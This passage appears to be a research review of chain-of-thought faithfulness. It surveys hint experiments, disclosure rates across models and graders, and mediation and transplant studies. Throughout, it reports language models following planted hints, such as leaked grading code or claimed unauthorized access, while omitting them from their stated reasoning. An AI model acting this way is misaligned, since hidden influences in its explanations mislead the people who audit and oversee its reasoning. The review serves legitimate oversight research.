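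If the baseline failures were of this kind, a guess could fix them without supplying any knowledge. Suppose a model works out that a hurricane has hit the UK and ends with "True", but the scoring program accepts only "yes" or "no". Adding "Guess: yes" shows the model which word to use. Its answer now counts as correct, and the researchers record a flip. The trace omits the guess, but it may otherwise be accurate, because the guess affected only the wording of the answer. A guess might also help a model that tends to repeat itself by giving it a place to stop.

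LLaMA can solve 83% of GSM8K problems unaided, yet it scored only 37.8% when the prompt contained the correct answer. Even a model that ignored the hint completely should have scored far higher, which suggests that many replies remained unreadable. Richards and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign that models do not always use the hint, and that may explain some of them.

None of this shows how many of the 180 flips were format repairs. Richards and colleagues may have left such cases out of the sample, although they do not mention doing so. The flips least likely to be format repairs come from the three comparisons where the baseline is close to the score elsewhere, namely Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K and LLaMA on ARC-Easy. Researchers could settle the question by publishing the 180 pairs of replies, since readers could then see whether the first reply in each pair gave a wrong answer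 or no answer.

A smaller problem is that most of the published accuracies don't fit the stated sample size. With 150 questions per dataset, every accuracy should be a multiple of 1/150, but only 5 of the 36 are. All 36 fit a test of 400 questions, so perhaps they come from a larger sample than the paper describes. This would not change the annotations, but the size of the pool from which the annotated cases were drawn is unclear. LLaMA's net gain implies at least 45 flips with 150 questions per dataset and at least 120 with 400.

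### What the experiment supports

These traces exist however the doubts are resolved. In each of the six models, at least 11 of 30 flips came with a valid derivation that omitted an answer available in the prompt. Even if many of the 87 cases were format repairs, it would be surprising if all were, because models in the three sound comparisons also gained from the guess.

The experiment provides less evidence about how useful checking the steps is, because it has no comparison group. Richards and colleagues did not annotate traces for questions the models answered correctly without help, so the share of valid traces among them is unknown. For models this small, it could also be about half, in which case a faulty step would not indicate hidden evidence.

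In their conclusion, Richards and colleagues go further and call chains of thought "structurally post-hoc". They reasoned that a trace that constructs the answer should explicitly integrate the new evidence, while a rationalization will ignore it. But a guess can also change the steps, which then produce the answer, as may have happened in the fish example. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* and Zaman and Srivastava both argue that a trace can omit a hint and still affect the answer. Comparing two transcripts cannot rule this out.

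The word "structurally" also extends the claim to all chains of thought, which 180 flips in small models cannot establish. Richards and colleagues cite earlier work by Lanham and colleagues in which models' answers depended heavily on their traces in some settings and not at all in others.

Their method finds correct-but-incomplete traces only where the experimenters have planted an answer, and they say nobody can currently estimate how often such traces occur on ordinary questions. They also note that the tasks are simple, that the models may have seen similar problems in training, and that each task had a single fixed prompt. Harder tasks would take much more human effort to annotate, and the researchers do not think anyone has shown that language models can take over the judging. For high-stakes uses, they would rather rely on systems that record the actions actually carried out, such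 as searches and calculations.

Richards and colleagues argue that these limits do not undermine their central claim, because the failure appears even where it is easiest to judge whether reasoning is correct. This argument reasonably defends the claim that such traces exist, but it does not address the missing control or the low baselines, which bear on whether the guess determined the answer.

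## Hint experiments on larger models: how often the influence is disclosed

Richards and colleagues annotated 180 traces, and only 7 acknowledged the guess. Larger models, and models trained specifically for reasoning, usually disclose hints more often than that. Published rates range from near 0% to above 90%, depending on the model, the kind of hint and the grader.

Most of these studies score whether a trace discloses the hint, not whether its steps are valid. The rate at which traces omit the hint is therefore only an upper limit on the rate of correct-but-incomplete explanations. If a model omits the hint in 75% of its flips and half of those traces are valid, then 37.5% of its flips come with a correct-but-incomplete explanation. Without checking the steps, we know only that the figure is between 0% and 75%. Several studies also use only hints that point to wrong answers, and when a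 question has one right answer, a trace that reaches a wrong one is unlikely to be valid.

### Early results

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which had no special training in reasoning, left biases in the prompt out of their explanations. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes two of the methods Turpin's team used. They either reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always (A), or added a suggested answer.

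Two years later, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the idea on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects from law to physics, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They had six ways of pointing to an option:

- A person, such as a Stanford professor, endorses it.
- An earlier reply in the conversation, attributed to the model, already gives it.
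- A black square marks it, as in a series of example questions.
- Metadata attached to the question lists it as the answer.
- The prompt contains grading code that accepts only that option.
- A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the answer.

Chen and colleagues corrected for answers that change by chance, assuming that these changes spread evenly over the options. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and adding a wrong hint moves 30 answers to the hinted option and 10 to the two options that were neither hinted nor originally chosen. That is about 5 chance switches per option, so about 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. If 10 of those 30 traces disclose the hint, the corrected disclosure rate is 10/25 = 40%, instead of 10/30 = 33%.

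Claude disclosed the hints 25% of the time on average and R1 39%, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. For the more worrying kinds of hint, including unauthorized access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's 19%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions earlier findings that some reasoning models denied seeing any hints while using them.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in an environment that rewarded them for choosing a wrong option when a hint pointed to it. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test scenarios they disclosed using the hint less than 2% of the time. In an example from Anthropic, the model favors the factually correct option, then abruptly switches to the hinted one without giving a reason. The explanation omits the hint's influence, but it is not correct-but-incomplete, because a reader can see that the answer does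 not follow from the reasoning.

### Whether models leave hints out to save space

Traces that omitted the hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that disclosed it, so Anthropic rejects the explanation that models omit hints to be brief. But question difficulty may account for the difference in length, because disclosure was also lower on harder questions and models tend to write more about those. Comparing traces of the same question would control for difficulty.

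Even so, brevity is a weak explanation, since mentioning a hint takes only a sentence. *Inference-Time-Compute*, a research note that later grew into a paper by Chua and Evans, makes this point about ordinary models (those without special reasoning training). The ordinary Gemini and Qwen models it tested wrote 10 to 15 sentences on average, yet seldom mentioned the hint.

Comparing models shows no clear effect of trace length either. In *Lie to Me*, OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and disclosed 57% of the hints that changed its answers. GPT-OSS-120B had a median of 951 tokens and disclosed 85%.

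### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Training models to reason appears to increase disclosure, despite the low rates from Chen and colleagues. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary ones on MMLU questions and found that the reasoning models disclosed the hint's influence much more often. A trace counted only if it made clear that the hint had affected the answer, so repeating the hint's text was not enough. The table gives the percentage of flips in which a trace met this standard.

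| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside an option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for an option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An earlier answer attributed to the model | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When the hint was the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base as R1, disclosed it only 7% of the time. In another test, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure?", and hardly any model, reasoning or non-reasoning, acknowledged that the question had changed its answer.

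A model could score well by mentioning every hint, so Chua and Evans also calculated an F1 score, which penalizes models for citing hints that did not change their answers. The reasoning models still did better by this measure.

Chua and Evans suspect the difference comes from how developers train the two kinds of model. Ordinary models often learn from a reward model, which is a second model that scores whole responses according to human preferences. It scores one response at a time, without information that a hint changed the answer, so it may treat a mention of the hint as confused or made up. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers and ignored what the trace contained. To test this explanation, they asked GPT-4o to act as a reward model, and it strongly preferred the responses that left the hint out. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models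 that developers use.

### One model, many disclosure rates

Most of these studies include R1, so comparing its results can show how much the disclosure rate depends on the experiment. *Lie to Me* tested R1 and 11 other open-weight models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, using only wrong hints. Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. Their strong hint was a developer's note claiming that the correct answer was (A).

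| Study | Hints | R1's disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six types, some correct and some wrong | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| *Lie to Me*, graded by Claude Sonnet 4 | Five types, all wrong | 74.8% |
| *Lie to Me*, graded by keywords and a panel of three models | The same five types | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | A developer's note, wrong | 30 of 31 flips (97%) |

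The two rows from *Lie to Me* describe the same traces. Across all 12 models, Claude Sonnet 4 found disclosure in 69.7% of flips, and the keyword method found it in 82.6%. The difference was largest when the hint was an expert's opinion, where Claude Sonnet 4 found disclosure in 53.9% of flips and the keyword method in 97.3%. The keyword method accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. Most of the traces with this hint evidently mentioned the professor, but in many of them the opinion did not appear to be a reason for the answer.

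The figures in *Lie to Me* do not support very well its conclusion that the ranking of the models is stable under both methods. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 according to Claude Sonnet 4 and first according to the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B drops from third to ninth. A buyer comparing models by disclosure rate could choose differently depending on the method.

Redwood Research also tested R1 in its 2026 replication and could not reproduce the results of Chen and colleagues. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than they had reported, and it disclosed them far more often according to the main grader, Claude Opus 4.8. Running some of the questions through a second provider gave similar results. When Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, graded the traces, the disclosure rate came close to the published 39%. The choice of grader may therefore explain much of the difference in disclosure,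 but not why R1 followed fewer hints, since that is measured from the answers alone.

One of the disputed traces is about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin and understands that she will die without it. Leaked grading code in the prompt points to the wrong option, which is to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, R1 argues at length that she is competent and may refuse, and it holds that view to the end. It mentions the code several times and notes that it shouldn't rely on it. Its final answer is nevertheless to ask for a guardian. Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure because the reasoning mentions the code and the answer changed to match it. Claude 3 Opus did not, because R1 argued against using the code.

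R1 also explained its final answer. The explanation recommends a guardian because the stakes are high and the patient has no family, and it never mentions the code. Someone who read only this explanation would see a fairly reasonable argument for the wrong option.

Such differences between the reasoning and the final explanation seem to be common. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap this large suggests that readers who can't see the reasoning will miss most of these mentions.

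### Whether newer models still follow hints

Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests of each new model, and some of these cards suggest that hint experiments no longer work. According to the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, the model used clues in the prompt much less than its predecessors and "in some settings essentially not at all". The card for Sonnet 4.5 described the earlier experiments as no longer meaningful, because they relied on misbehavior that Anthropic rarely saw in recent models.

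An Anthropic researcher pointed out to Redwood Research that this was a mistake. The replication covered ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight reasoning models, using the same six types of hint and questions from the same two test sets. All thirty models followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the models in the 2025 study, but much more often than "essentially not at all". Among the Claude models, Fable 5 followed wrong hints most often. The newest GPT and Gemini Flash models tested followed them at least as often as the Claude models.

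How often Sonnet 4.5 followed a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. It almost never adopted a wrong answer because a user suggested it, but it followed the black-square hint on 24% of the eligible questions and followed hints in leaked grading code even more often. Evaluators who tested only user suggestions could easily have concluded that the model no longer followed hints.

GPT-5 disclosed hints fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they were among the models that followed wrong hints most. This could mean that newer GPT models conceal more of what influences them. But the graders saw only summaries of the reasoning for all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, and those summaries may have left out the hints. GPT-5's reasoning was summarized too, so the decline didn't come from a switch from raw traces to summaries, but it could have come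 from a change in how OpenAI summarizes.

People designed the replication, and an automated research system ran nearly all of the experiments. The replication's author reported checking the results repeatedly and being about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions were accurate.

### Correct hints and wrong hints

All thirty models disclosed correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Correct hints are also more likely to be accompanied by valid reasoning steps, so models seem to disclose hints least when readers are least likely to notice an omission.

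Part of the gap comes from how the grader defined disclosure. The grader did not count traces that mentioned the hint but reached the answer independently, and such traces are more likely when the hint is correct. Counting any mention as disclosure reduced the gap to about 21 points.

Chance is a more serious problem, because a model may correct a wrong answer when asked the same question again. Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 15% of repeated runs without the hint, and Opus 4.1 in about 31%. The correction used by Chen and colleagues does not account for this, because it assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the options. They tend to land on the correct option, which is also the hinted one. When that happens, a trace that omits the hint still lowers the model's disclosure rate.

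Redwood Research therefore asked each missed question five times without the hint and dropped the roughly 41% that the model answered correctly at least once. The median gap then fell from 34 to 19 points, but it remained in all thirty models. This check can miss questions that the model sometimes answers correctly without the hint, since a model that gets a question right one time in ten would usually fail all five attempts. But few of the flips on such questions would be due to chance, so the remaining problem is probably small.

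The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty. The replication could use nearly every question for wrong hints but only the missed ones for correct hints, and dropping questions that a model sometimes answered correctly made the second set harder still. Since Chen and colleagues found less disclosure on harder questions, difficulty may account for some of the remaining 19 points. Models follow wrong hints more often on the harder test set, which makes the two groups of flips closer in difficulty, though probably not equal. The numbers for individual models are also noisy, because most models had only 14 to 63 eligible questions for correct hints on MMLU and 11 to 83 on GPQA, even before the re-asking check.

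*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) used the same questions for correct and wrong hints, which largely avoids the difference in difficulty. It gave two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, mathematics and logic problems without answer options. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems, Gemini acknowledged a hint attributed to a professor in 11% of its traces when the hint was correct and 63% when it was wrong. GPT-4o acknowledged neither. These percentages cover all traces, including those where the model would have answered correctly without the hint. Gemini solved 68% of the problems without help, so its 11% understates how often it disclosed correct hints that it needed.

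The gap is likely because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, and the model then discusses the conflict. Cornish and Rogers's puzzle results fit this explanation. When the developer's note was wrong, R1 mentioned it in 283 of 299 traces (94.6%) and almost always rechecked its work. When the note was right, R1 mentioned it in only 2 of 146 traces (1.4%) and rechecked its work 45% of the time, compared with 62% without a note.

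However, R1 solved 444 of the 445 puzzles without a hint, so a correct note had almost no wrong answers to change, and the 1.4% doesn't measure how often R1 disclosed a hint that changed its answer. Cornish and Rogers argue that the model still has to choose to ignore the note, and that a faithful trace would report this choice. By that standard, a trace would have to list everything in the prompt that the model did not use. The drop in rechecking is better evidence of an undisclosed influence, though the note affected how much the model checked, not what it answered.

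The form of a correct hint also affects how often a model acknowledges it. In some of the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, the hint was an arithmetic expression that evaluated to the answer rather than the answer itself. Gemini acknowledged these hints in 86% to 92% of its traces on GSM-Hard and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Marioriyad and colleagues describe high acknowledgment of such hints as a general result, but GPT-4o's rates on the same two sets were 7% to 39%. A model can copy a plain number without any visible work, but it has to evaluate an expression before using it, and for Gemini this may have meant writing the expression down.

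GPT-4o's results on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, show why researchers need to check a trace's steps as well as whether it discloses the hint. GPT-4o solved 18% of the problems unaided. When the prompt contained the correct answer, labeled as restricted data, it got 71% right but acknowledged the hint in only 3% of its traces. The leaked answers must have decided about half of its responses, and nearly all of the traces for those responses didn't mention them. But knowing the final number seldom shows how to derive it, so GPT-4o probably wrote many false steps for problems it could not solve unaided. Marioriyad and colleagues did not check the steps, so it is unknown how many of these traces were correct but incomplete rather than wrong.

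### Hints that reach the model through tools

In all the experiments so far, the hint is in the prompt. Models that work as agents also use software tools to fetch and read emails, documents and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disclose less when the same information comes through a tool.

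The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked about matters of opinion or style, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added text that revealed what the user would prefer. This text was either a direct summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call that the researchers had written into the conversation.

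A trace counted as disclosure only if it stated a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. Mentioning the preference was not enough. All 15 models met this standard less often when the text came from a tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also disclosed less when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Inability to read the material did not explain this, because when 11 of the models had to identify the preference directly in a separate test, each was right more than 80% of the time.

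Gema and colleagues could adjust the amount of reasoning in six of the models. At every setting, these models still disclosed the influence more often when the text came from the user. The two GPT-OSS models disclosed it more often as their traces got longer, but this may be partly because a longer trace gives the grader more chances to find a sentence that counts as disclosure.

These results are harder to interpret than those from questions with a right answer, because it is less clear when the added text changed the response. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the text and took one with it. But each scenario appeared with preferences for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would match the user's preference half the time. Answers matched the preference in 58% of cases when the user's message summarized it and in 43% when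 a tool returned raw material. If more of the matches in the tool condition were coincidences, the model had not decided to follow the preference in those cases and had no such decision to disclose, which could explain part of the difference in disclosure. The data include both versions of each scenario, so comparing a model's answers across the two would show how often the preference changed the side it took.

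## Causal experiments: whether the omitted evidence works through the written reasoning

Disclosure rates measure how often a trace leaves out a hint that changed the answer, but not how the rest of the trace relates to that answer. The model may have taken its answer straight from the hint, in which case the trace is unconnected to the answer. Or the trace may report the reasoning that produced the answer and leave out only the hint.

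An auditor would treat a partial report differently from a disconnected trace. If the trace is a partial report, the model used the written steps to reach its answer, so correcting a bad step should correct the answer. If the trace is disconnected, changing the steps will not change the answer.

Researchers have argued for both views. Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava defend the partial-report view. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) lists what would show that the written text carries the reasoning: changing a relevant step changes the answer, extra text without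 that content does not have the same benefit, and the model has not settled on the answer internally before writing the steps.

### Whether models use what they have written

Some models act on the text in their traces. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models normally included the expected item (here, Einstein) more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the trace, for example one about avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. With the insertion, DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item in 44% of its lists, and the other two, both Qwen models, did so in 7% and 14%. When asked why it had left the item out, R1 gave the inserted reason only 35% of the time. But an explicit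 instruction to omit something is an unusually strong intervention, so these results don't show that a model depends on the ordinary steps it writes for itself.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, found much less dependence. They replaced the activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer) at the positions of the trace with activations from a run without a trace, and measured how much less likely the reference answer became. They compared this drop with the effect of the same substitution at random other positions. On their scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-4B scored 0.000 and phi-4 scored 0.007. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, although it is about a quarter the size of phi-4. Mathematics problems that needed longer calculations tended to give higher scores.

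A score near zero does not prove that a model ignored its trace. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that the model may read the trace in an early layer and copy the information to other positions, where substitutions in later layers would miss it. Their experiment also doesn't use hints, so it can't show how a hint's influence reaches the answer.

### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers can separate the two routes by pasting the trace written for one prompt after the other prompt and having the model answer from there. Let x be the prompt without the hint and xₕ the prompt with it. Let c be the trace the model writes after x, and cₕ the trace it writes after xₕ. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it has prompt x and trace c, and likewise for the other three pairs.

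Averaged over questions, the two effects are

natural direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

natural indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect comes from keeping the hint out of the prompt while switching to the trace that the hint produced. Suppose the probabilities of the hinted answer are as follows.

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
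|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. Here they sum to the total effect, 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, but they don't always. If the last cell were 0.95, the total effect would be 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and the extra 0.10 would appear only when the hint and the new trace occurred together.

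A large indirect effect shows that the text is enough to pass on the hint's influence, but not when the model chose its answer. A model could settle on 42 immediately and then write sums that justify it, which would still lead another run to 42. Mediation through the trace is therefore compatible with post-hoc rationalization. A large direct effect with almost no indirect effect is better evidence that a trace is disconnected.

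### Traces that omit the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) measured these effects in traces that omit a hint. They tested three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) and repeated part of the work on Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. The questions came from ARC-Easy, OpenbookQA (elementary science) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts). The hint was an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor, metadata listing an answer, or a black square beside an option. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen option that the model had not picked without the hint.

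Before measuring mediation, they ran a filler-token test in which they replaced the whole trace with three dots, left the hint in the prompt and asked for the answer again. The table gives the results for Gemma on the 2,376 ARC-Easy questions.

| Hint | Flips | Flips where the trace omits the hint | Of those, answer changes without the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,427 (60%) | 1,181 (83%) | 531 (45%) |
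| Metadata | 2,282 (96%) | 2,272 (99.6%) | 427 (19%) |
| Black square | 69 (3%) | 69 (100%) | 34 (49%) |

Gemma's answer depended on the trace least often when metadata supplied the hint. The difference between hint types was larger for Llama-3.3-70B, whose answer changed in only 1 of 659 cases with metadata hints. The hint was still in the prompt and may have been enough on its own, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored its trace.

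The results for Llama-3-8B cover only 273 of its 2,503 traces that omitted the hint, largely because many of the others were empty or contained only end-of-text markers. An empty trace omits the hint but explains nothing, so it should not count as an incomplete explanation.

In a second test, Zaman and Srivastava changed the model's parameters. For each step in a trace, they trained the model to be less likely to produce that step, then asked the question again without a trace. They counted the trace as faithful if unlearning at least one step changed the answer. With the professor hint, 65% to 94% of the eligible traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed, depending on the dataset, compared with 0% to 34% for Gemma.

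This unlearning test is weaker evidence about the written text, since it covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. A changed answer suggests that the model relied on the knowledge a step expresses, whether or not it used the sentence. Longer traces are also more likely to pass by chance. For Gemma on OpenbookQA, unlearning a step changed about 3% of the answers to other questions, so a five-step trace would pass by chance about 14% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵). Gemma's pass rate was 13%. Llama-3.2-3B's pass rate on the same dataset was 94%, which is far too high for chance to explain.

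The researchers also used the logit lens, a technique that translates a network's intermediate activations into the words they would predict. In traces that never mentioned the professor, words such as "Stanford" sometimes ranked among the top five predictions, often near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", or at the start of a numbered step. These rankings show that information about the hint was present at those points, but not that the model used it.

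The mediation analysis tests more directly whether a hint works through the written reasoning. With the professor hint, the indirect effect, which passes through the trace, was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset and often about as large as the direct effect. Traces that left out the professor therefore still carried part of the professor's influence. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer outright and so encourages rationalization, while a black square is subtle enough to work through the reasoning.

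Qwen-3-32B was an exception. The traces it wrote when given metadata hints made the hinted answer slightly less likely than its ordinary traces did, so on average the hints cannot have made that answer more likely through the written reasoning.

The relative size of the two effects is less certain than their existence. Several traces printed in the paper end by stating the answer. If those sentences remained when the researchers exchanged traces, the model could have copied the answer, which would inflate the indirect effect and shrink the direct one.

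Chance may also explain part of the black-square result, because Zaman and Srivastava counted every switch to the hinted option, without the correction that Chen and colleagues had used. Gemma switched on only 3% of ARC-Easy questions with black squares, and Llama-3.3-70B on 6 of 500 OpenbookQA questions. If a small change in wording happens to alter the reasoning and therefore the answer, the trace would not be expected to mention the hint, but the analysis would still record an indirect effect. Chance matters much less for the metadata result, because Gemma switched on 96% of the questions.

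### Whether more attempts reveal compression

Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that if compression explains many of these omissions, more attempts at the same question should turn up a trace that does mention the hint. To test this, they generated 128 traces per question and kept the n traces that reached the hinted answer. If d of those disclose the hint, the probability that a random selection of k traces contains at least one disclosure is

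faithful@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma's score came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, the score hardly rose for most models.

Growth with k shows that disclosure varies between attempts at the same question. If a model always disclosed the hint on some questions and never on others, the score would stay flat. But growth alone does not show compression. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of disclosing the hint, the chance of at least one disclosure in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, whatever the reason for the other omissions. Extra attempts also don't give any single trace more room, and Chen and colleagues found that traces omitting the hint were longer on average than those disclosing it.

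Zaman and Srivastava anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if disclosure were random, the scores should grow similarly for every type of hint, perhaps from different starting rates. They take the nearly flat curves for metadata and black squares as evidence that the hint type determines whether a model can produce a trace that discloses the hint at all.

But different single-run disclosure rates could produce those curves. In single runs on ARC-Easy, Gemma disclosed the professor hint in 17% of flips and the metadata hint in 0.4%. If these rates were constant, 16 attempts would give at least one disclosure 95% of the time for the professor hint and 7% of the time for the metadata hint. The paper also cites its mediation results in reply, which support the partial-report view better than faithful@k does.

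The language model that judged disclosure, gpt-oss-20b, was also unreliable. On 100 flips that the researchers labeled by hand, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. The published figures fit a tally in which the researchers found 16 disclosures and the judge found 14, with 5 in common. The judge agreed with the researchers on 80 traces, but labeling every trace as silent would have matched their labels on 84.

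The judge's false alarms accumulate as k grows. In that tally, the judge reported disclosure in 9 of the 84 traces that the researchers considered silent. If such errors were independent, a set of 16 silent traces would have a more than 80% chance of containing at least one false disclosure. The error rate must be much lower for metadata hints, where the judge almost never reported disclosure, but errors could account for much of the rise with the professor hint. The researchers repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on only the traces that contained no words from the hint, and the trends hardly changed, so those tests are less exposed to the judge's mistakes.

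### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tracked the indirect effect sentence by sentence to see where the influence enters a trace. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B MMLU questions with and without a hint, in which a professor endorsed a wrong option, and ran each version 100 times. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more frequent. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

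They then placed the first sentence of each trace after the question, without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. Because these prompts contained no hint, any increase in how often the model gave the hinted answer had to come from the transplanted text.

The hinted answer usually became more frequent gradually as the model received more of the trace, and a single sentence seldom produced most of the change. The unhinted model also did not immediately reject the transplanted reasoning, as it might have if the hint had led to obviously illogical steps.

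Resampling has an advantage over inserting handwritten sentences. Elsewhere in the paper, Macar and colleagues tried to discourage models from blackmail in a fictional office scenario. Sentences the model generated for that point in the trace changed its behavior much more than sentences written by people or taken from other traces, which the model often ignored or overrode. Experiments with artificial edits may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its own text.

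The transplant experiment lacks a comparison with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers. The researchers chose traces that ended at the hinted answer, and such traces tend to contain sentences favoring it, whatever prompted them. The final sentences may almost state the answer, so some rise toward the end is inevitable. With the comparison, the researchers could have separated the hint's effect from what happens in any trace that reaches that answer.

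Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with the same model and acknowledged the same gap. They examined 40 traces that did not mention a misleading sentence in the prompt. In half the cases the sentence only asserted that a wrong option was correct, and in the other half it gave a made-up clinical claim supporting that option. When the prompt had contained the made-up claim, the transplanted text raised the wrong answer's probability to 50% about a third of the way through the typical trace. When the prompt had contained only the assertion, the probability did not reach 50% until 72% of the way through.

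A clinical claim gives the model something to reason about from the start, while a bare assertion may mainly affect how it concludes. But without the missing comparison, the late rise could reflect when models normally commit to an answer. Such omissions were also uncommon in this study, occurring in 2% to 19% of traces from the two models whose reasoning the researchers could read.

### Nudged reasoning

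As a model writes, it repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider. A hint in the prompt makes each choice somewhat more likely to favor the hinted answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". For example, they found that the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

Small nudges can add up to a large change in how often a model gives an answer. In an invented example, a trace involves ten independent choices, each with a 50% chance of favoring option B, and the model answers B when at least seven do. It answers B about 17% of the time. If a hint raises each chance to 60%, it answers B about 38% of the time. The hint more than doubles the frequency of B, but no single choice looks suspicious because each was almost as likely without the hint.

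One trace printed by Zaman and Srivastava depends on a single such choice. The question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate. Without a hint, the model correctly wrote that the path must be complete, or "closed". When metadata pointed to "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and concluded that it must be open. "Unobstructed" is a reasonable description of a working circuit, but it makes the wrong option sound natural.

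Training a model mainly for accuracy does little to encourage it to mention the hint. Such training rewards correct final answers, so the model learns to write sentences that help it reach them, such as intermediate results and checks. The professor's opinion, unlike an intermediate result, is already in the prompt, so repeating it usually adds nothing to the calculation. Mentioning the hint is more useful when it conflicts with the model's own reasoning, as with the wrong notes in Cornish and Rogers's puzzles.

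Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit post-hoc rationalization, because the hint encourages arguments for a particular answer. But they regard the traces as genuine but biased reasoning, and note that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. That failure rate shows that the model does not simply obey hints. It is less informative about the cases where the hint succeeds, because the model might still have chosen the answer before writing the trace. The gradual rise is also inconclusive, since a model composing a justification would make its case more convincing as it went on.

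Even so, the transplant and mediation results count against the claim by Richards and colleagues that chains of thought are "structurally post-hoc", if that means the text plays no part in producing the answer. Two of the small models in the mediation study are closely related to the ones Richards and colleagues tested, and in both of them, traces that omitted the professor's opinion carried some of its influence on the answer.

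### When the hint is right

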